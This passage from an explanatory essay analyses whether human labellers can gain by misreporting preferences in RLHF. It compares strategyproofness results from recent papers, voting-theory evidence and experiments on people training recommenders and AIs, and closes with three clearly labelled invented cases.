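If the method used the exact reported weights, it would be strategyproof for the same reason as the library example. Under the paper's assumption, the model provides as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. A labeller who wants more of a feature already counts on the positive side, so claiming to want it ten times as much does not change the result.

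The method has to estimate the weights, however, and errors can leave a small incentive to misreport. With d features, and leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the paper gives these limits:

gain from misreporting ≤ κ√(d/n)

welfare shortfall ≤ √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)

κ measures how poorly a labeller's comparisons cover the behaviours the model could adopt, and κ* measures how poorly they cover the best behaviour alone. Halving the limit on the gain takes four times as many comparisons per labeller. More labellers reduce the first part of the shortfall but increase the second. With ten times as many labellers, each has to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. These are upper limits, so the number of comparisons actually needed may be much lower.

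The assumptions are strong. Features must be known in advance, and the developer must be able to change one, such as length, without changing another, such as detail. The welfare limit also requires the median weight to approach the average weight as the number of labellers grows. The proof infers this from the absence of extreme weights, but the two can still differ when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of labellers give bluntness a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it a weight of −4. The median is 1, so the model becomes blunt even though the average is −1, and adding labellers with the same split of opinion does not change this.

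The median method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, which protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. Other researchers have proposed paying labellers in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

### When misreporting does not pay

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring result about pooled RLHF, in which the developer ignores who made each comparison. They assume that every question has two possible answers, that the AI model gives each answer with the probability the fitted scores predict, and that each question is equally common in training and in use.

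Under these conditions, training gives each person the same expected welfare as a simpler procedure that draws a labeller at random for each question and copies their choice. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, this procedure is a random dictatorship, one of Gibbard's strategyproof rules. It is strategyproof because a labeller's choice matters only when they are drawn, and then the truthful choice is best for them. If some people label certain questions more often than others do, as doctors might with medical questions, the procedure is no longer a random dictatorship but is still strategyproof.

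This result differs from the Borda example, in which burying helped A's supporters, because the AI model uses the same scores differently. Suppose the model receives each pair of answers from Green-Armytage's electorate equally often.

| The model chooses | Truthful | A's supporters bury B |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 82% | 64% |
| B over C | 88% | 57% |

Burying helps A against B but hurts A just as much against C, so A's average stays at 61 percent. B appears less often and C more often, which A's supporters don't want. If the model can instead choose among all three answers and training strongly favours the highest score, it chooses A almost every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result is therefore little reassurance about a model that a developer has optimised hard.

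The two papers also differ in their other assumptions:

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparisons | estimates each labeller's preferences separately | pools all comparisons |
| Effect of strong preferences | more influence for the labeller | none, if labellers always choose the answer they prefer |
| Trained model | adopts the behaviour with the highest estimated welfare | chooses between two answers with the learned probabilities |
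| Misreporting | can pay, and can do almost unlimited harm | does not pay |

In the example with 11 labellers, pooling removes the danger from exaggeration. The labeller who wants mentions of her town truly prefers b, so the model chooses b one time in 11 whether or not she exaggerates. The group gets about 9.1 of the 10 points available.

### Exaggeration with uncertain labellers

People do not always choose the answer they prefer, especially when they like both almost equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF can be manipulated when people choose this way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers one answer by 1 point would choose it 73 percent of the time. They can gain influence by choosing it every time instead. Exaggerating further always helps slightly, so there is no best report.

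The labeller only marks the preferred answer more consistently, so it is odd to call this lying, but it can hide how strongly people feel. The table shows two groups of 100 people choosing between blunt and gentle answers. Welfare is the group's total gain over a model that chooses by coin toss.

| Group | Blunt answers, truthful | Blunt answers, everyone exaggerates | Welfare, truthful | Welfare, everyone exaggerates |
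|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prefer blunt by 0.2, 40 prefer gentle by 3 | 35% | 60% | 16 | −11 |
| 60 prefer blunt by 0.2, 40 prefer gentle by 0.2 | 51% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.40 |

In the first group, truthful choices show that the minority cares far more. Exaggeration removes this information and leaves the group worse off than a coin toss would. In the second group, everyone cares equally, so exaggeration removes only random error and improves the result. By the majority standard, exaggeration helps both groups.

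Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF comes close to a random dictatorship when labellers are decisive, which leaves little room for exaggeration. Their guarantee is weak if labellers are nearly indifferent on even one question, and most people probably are.

### What the measurements cover

Worst-case theorems do not show how much harm to expect from ordinary disagreements. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can also lose almost all the available welfare, for example when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. They then use people's recorded choices in four areas to estimate how much welfare this method would lose in practice.

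In one dataset, Community Alignment, people in five countries compared language model answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from the 2,387 people who made at least 20 comparisons each. The other datasets cover who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, and whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash (the Moral Machine). The researchers estimated each person's preferences and compared a random dictatorship with the behaviour that would maximise total welfare.

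| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices the estimated preferences predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food charity | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

A margin of 0.60 means that questions split people 80 to 20 on average. The more people agreed, the less welfare the random dictatorship lost. These losses are substantial but far from the worst case. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, no strategyproof method can guarantee a tenth of a percent of the best possible welfare with 2,387 labellers. The random dictatorship kept 74 percent of it on Community Alignment. The comparison is loose because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over random choices.

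The Moral Machine figure deserves the least weight. The estimated preferences predicted people's other choices only slightly better than a coin toss, so some of the apparent disagreement may be error. The food charity data came from only 19 people.

All these estimates treat the recorded choices as truthful. They measure how much welfare a developer loses by using a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, instead of maximising welfare with full knowledge of people's preferences. They do not measure the harm from misreporting. But if all labellers exaggerated as much as possible, and each had the same influence on every question, pooled RLHF would become a random dictatorship, so the losses in the table also estimate how far full exaggeration would leave each group from the best possible result. Part of that shortfall would exist anyway, because pooled RLHF can fall short of the best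 result even with truthful labels.

Li and colleagues' simulations come closer to measuring the harm, because strategic voters lowered welfare in them. But those voters gave numerical scores to a neural network that chose election winners, rather than comparing a language model's answers. A direct test would be to train the same AI model twice, once on truthful comparisons and once on strategic ones from the same people, and measure how far each version ends up from the aggregate target.

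## Judging whether the voting results carry over to AI feedback

Until someone runs such a test, most of the evidence on whether misreporting helps or harms a group comes from voting. Where strategic voting improved results, several conditions tended to hold, though few cases met all of them. Voters knew at least roughly where the candidates stood and could change their votes or vote again in a later round. They chose among a few known options, and they mostly compromised instead of burying. Some supporters of every candidate voted strategically. Truthful voting would have produced a poor result.

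Developers can get feedback from paid raters, users who click a thumbs-up button, and members of the public consulted on how a model should behave. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each condition holds for each group.

| Condition | Paid raters | Users who click approval | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know the standings | No | No | If the organiser publishes totals |
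| People can revise in response | No | Only after the model changes | If voting stays open |
| Options are few and known | No | No | If there is a short list |
| Misreports are mostly compromises | No: comparisons allow burying | Partly | Depends on the ballot |
| Skill is evenly spread | Matters little without a stake | Doubtful | Doubtful if groups can organise |
| The truthful outcome is poor | If raters differ from the principals | If those who click differ from those who don't | Often, if each person has one vote |

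When a condition is missing, there is one less reason to expect misreporting to improve decisions, and sometimes there is also no reason to misreport. But a missing condition does not prove that misreporting does harm.

### Knowing the standings

Voters who abandon their favorite candidate for a compromise need to know that their favorite has no real chance of winning. A paid rater sees two outputs but not how other raters judged them, and a user who clicks thumbs-up sees a single answer. Neither can tell whether the style they like best is winning, so they can't work out which compromise would help.

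People giving AI feedback can still exaggerate a slight preference, because doing so requires no knowledge of what anyone else wants. Keeping other people's preferences secret therefore prevents the kind of misreporting that most often helped in elections, but not the kind that hides how strongly people feel.

Users can eventually see how the model changes and adjust their clicks, but they can't tell how much of the change came from other people's feedback. A consultation can work more like iterative voting if the organiser shows the totals and lets people change their answers.

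### Options and misreports

While an election has a list of candidates, Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model has an effectively unlimited number of possible responses, and that people judge only a small sample of them. A rater who wants to stop a bad behaviour therefore can't choose an acceptable alternative from a short list of contenders.

The form of the question determines which misreports are possible. Comparisons let users bury an answer, while a thumbs-up button lets them approve an answer they don't really like or withhold approval from one they do. If a consultation gives everyone one vote among a few published behaviours, voters can't bury any of the options.

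A developer could use a computer to search for profitable misreports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this approach for auctions run by neural networks. The developer estimates each bidder's "regret", the most they could gain by misreporting, and trains the network to keep it low. But a weak search can miss the best false report and make the auction look safer than it is. This would be an even greater concern for AI feedback, because the range of outputs is unlimited.

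### Skill and the truthful baseline

Paid raters have a different reason to be strategic. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two common checks on their work. Developers can compare a rater's answers with "gold-standard" answers they wrote themselves, or measure how often raters agree with each other. A rater whose job depends on these checks has reason to report what they expect the developer or the other raters to say. This is useful if the developer wants raters to apply company policy, but it hides disagreement if the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

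In a consultation, an organised group can tell its members how to answer, while everyone else has to work it out alone. Inviting a random sample of the population makes this coordination harder, because the group can't choose who takes part. Coyne also argues that people's answers can have authority over the developer only if those people are a random or representative sample.

Strategic plurality votes often helped because truthful ballots left out voters' second choices. Pooled comparisons leave less room for improvement because they already work much like a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that this favours answers many people find acceptable over those that people either love or hate. Critics object that Borda can favour bland options. Burying doesn't correct this, because it lowers the scores of widely acceptable answers without showing how much anyone values a distinctive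 one.

Truthful feedback can also be poor because the raters want different things from the users. If paid raters prefer longer answers than users do, training on their honest comparisons will make the model too long-winded. Strategic reporting won't correct this unless raters know what users want and want to help them get it.

### What elections do not have

Unlike a false vote, which affects one election, a false comparison between AI responses can affect answers to questions the rater never saw. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from the judged responses and sampled prompts to others, and from the sampled raters to the wider population. Suppose a user wants blunt criticism of her essays but gentle replies when she is grieving. If she exaggerates her taste for blunt criticism, the reward model may learn that people like bluntness in general, and the replies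 she gets when grieving may become harsher. If she foresees this, she has a reason to be careful about exaggerating. The same generalisation means that a small group can change the AI's behaviour on many topics by giving false answers about only one.

The outcome is also continuous, so misreports can matter without a close race. Under plurality, one person's misreport changes nothing unless there is a near-tie, but in an average of n slider settings, moving one slider by 10 points always moves the result by 10/n points. One person's effect is therefore tiny when n is large. Training also usually penalises a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the damage from misreports unless the developer optimises strongly for the highest score.

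Developers can also interpret feedback in different ways, whereas an election result is normally binding. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgment to new cases, and the developer can then overrule them. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have the authority, like a small legislature, to decide how the model behaves.

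A rater who ignores company policy and marks what he personally prefers is making an error if his job is to extend the developer's judgment, but if he has authority as a representative, he is doing what he should. If the developer treats answers as evidence, it may suspect exaggeration and discount extreme answers, and people who honestly feel strongly will then lose influence.

The wording of the question also matters. One of Coyne's example questions is whether most people would find an output offensive, and another is whether the system should be able to produce it. People answering the second can see what their answer will be used for, so they have a clearer reason to answer strategically.

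### What people do when they train a system

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what a system learns. They built a music player and analysed data from 657 participants. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. The player chose songs at random for everybody, so differences in behaviour between the groups could not come from differences in the songs.

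Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, on average, in a five-minute session and skipped through songs faster. The researchers also told some participants that the system gave the most weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave the most to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second.

These figures show that people adapt to a system, but not that they give it false information, since someone may honestly give more likes when likes count for more. The survey at the end is better evidence of misreporting. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others ignored songs they enjoyed because they did not want too many similar ones. Both tactics rely on the system to generalise from one song to others.

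About 47 percent of participants said they did something like this on platforms they normally use. That number is uncertain because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely across ten attempts.

A user who misleads a music service mostly affects their own recommendations. The participants who thought they were teaching the system about general tastes are more like people who train a shared AI model, and they tried less hard to influence the system. However, they expected nothing in return, whereas users of a shared model are affected by how it is trained.

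The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people are equally skilled at strategic reporting. Expecting recommendations led people who often used music recommendation services to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among those who rarely used them. Age made no consistent difference. If frequent users of an AI model also give more strategic feedback, the model may move toward what they want and away from what occasional users want.

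People may also change their behaviour for the sake of others. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to offers to split $10. Both sides received their shares if the participant accepted, and nothing if the participant refused. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did. In a second experiment, participants rejected unfair offers just as often when only other people would meet the AI as when they would meet it themselves.

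Being fair cost participants little. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round came up, or less than a cent on average. The researchers also did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what effect their choices would have.

Whether the extra rejections count as misreports depends on what the developer wants to learn. They overstate how often people would turn down money in ordinary life. But if the developer wants to learn what offers an AI should make, the rejections may be more accurate than the choices people make when they aren't training a model. When people change their behaviour during training, the model can therefore end up closer to the aggregate target.

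The effect can outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting more offers even after the researchers told them their responses no longer trained anything, and the researchers concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit.

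A later experiment, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025), gave people a clearer chance to profit from training. The AI would learn how to respond to offers that the participants or other people made in a later session. Participants could accept low offers to earn money immediately and teach the AI to accept their own low offers later. They generally rejected unfair offers instead of misreporting for profit. The researchers suggest that participants relied on intuition, though they may also have wanted the AI to insist on fairness.

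People may act less fairly in large groups. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions affected what an algorithm learned. When each person had less influence, their decisions became more selfish, and so did the algorithm's. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility, because the incentives had not changed. People who share a model with millions of others may therefore have little reason to work out how to misreport to their advantage, but may also feel less obliged to consider everyone else.

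### Answers without a stable preference

A person can misreport a preference only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much AI feedback does not reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

People who rate the same or similar material more than once don't always rate it consistently. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20 percent of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even though the two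 prompts meant the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange, and judged that 57 percent reflected no real preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figure is not an estimate for all feedback. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better than another.

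Random answers would do limited harm to pooled comparisons. If a fifth of the people in Green-Armytage's electorate chose at random and the rest were truthful, the average win rates of B, A and C would move from 74, 61 and 15 percent to about 69, 59 and 22 percent, so the order would stay the same. But the gaps would shrink, making it easier for a strategic group to change the order.

In PluriHarms, people with more consistent ratings judged prompts to be more harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, but it's unclear whether this makes the verdicts more accurate. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about their ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent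 people would improve a reward model.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could even help strategic ones. Someone who always gives the highest or lowest rating to push the model in one direction will pass a consistency test more easily than an honest person who is unsure. Where people have no stable preferences, there is no clear aggregate preference for the model to match, so the harm from misreporting is hard to define, let alone measure.

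### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented. Each involves 1,000 people, all principals of the model. In the first two, a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.6 and a last choice 0 unless stated otherwise.

A company runs an open poll, with running totals, on how its model should respond to health questions. The model can refer people to a doctor, explain the possible treatments, or recommend one. Each person has one vote and can change it until the poll closes.

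- 420 people rank refer, explain, recommend;
- 330 rank recommend, explain, refer;
- 250 rank explain, recommend, refer.

If everyone votes truthfully, "refer" wins, although 580 people like it least. "Explain" is third in the totals, so its 250 supporters have reason to compromise on "recommend". If at least 91 of them do, "recommend" wins. This is better by the majority standard, and it raises total welfare from 420 to 480. The best result would be "explain", which would raise total welfare to 700 and beat either rival in a pairwise vote.

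The French elections suggest that some people will keep voting for their favourite even when it can't win. If too few people switch, "refer" still wins and the misreports do neither good nor harm. The misreporting is therefore unlikely to move the model away from the aggregate target. This conclusion could change if supporters of "explain" value their second choice, "recommend", at less than 0.36, because its victory would then lower total welfare, though a majority would still prefer it to "refer".

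A developer asks 1,000 people to compare answers in three styles, with every pair equally common, and pools their anonymous comparisons. It fits a single set of scores to them, then optimises so strongly that the model almost always uses the highest-scoring style. From best to worst, 450 people rank the styles brief, detailed, humorous; 400 rank them detailed, brief, humorous; and 150 rank them detailed, humorous, brief.

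| | Truthful | Supporters of brief answers bury detailed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of detailed answers | 77.5% | 55% |
| Average win rate of brief answers | 65% | 65% |
| Average win rate of humorous answers | 7.5% | 30% |

Supporters of brief answers can make them win by marking humorous answers as better than detailed ones. This takes more than 250 supporters and lowers total welfare from 820 to 690. If the 400 people who rank brief answers second retaliate by marking humorous answers above brief ones, detailed answers win again. But they may never notice that they need to if the totals aren't published.

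Misreporting would therefore harm the aggregate target by both standards, but probably only if someone organised it. The experiments give little reason to expect hundreds of people to find the same tactic on their own. An organiser would not need to know which answers people will see, because an instruction like "always mark down the detailed answer" would be enough.

The verdict would change if the model instead chose between two answers at a time, with the probabilities the scores predict. As in Green-Armytage's electorate, burying would then not make the buriers' favourite more common, so they would have no reason to do it.

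A developer has 1,000 people each set a slider from 0 to 100 for how formal the model should be, and uses the average. Of these people, 600 want 30 and 400 want 70. Those who exaggerate move their slider to 0 or 100.

| Who exaggerates | Setting | Total distance from people's wishes | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46 | 19,200 | 384,000 |
| Everyone | 40 | 18,000 | 420,000 |
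| Only the 400 | 58 | 21,600 | 528,000 |

If everyone exaggerates, the two sides' exaggerations partly cancel out and the setting moves by only six points. Nobody can then get closer to what they want by changing their own slider. As with the averaged bluntness ratings, the two measures of loss give conflicting results, so it isn't clear that misreporting does harm.

If only the 400 exaggerate, the result is worse by both measures. Who exaggerates therefore matters most, and unequal skill could easily make the exaggeration one-sided, just as it let strategic families take places from truthful ones in school choice. The developer might notice a cluster of answers at 100 and none at 0, but it could not tell from the sliders alone whether those people were exaggerating or really wanted a very formal model.
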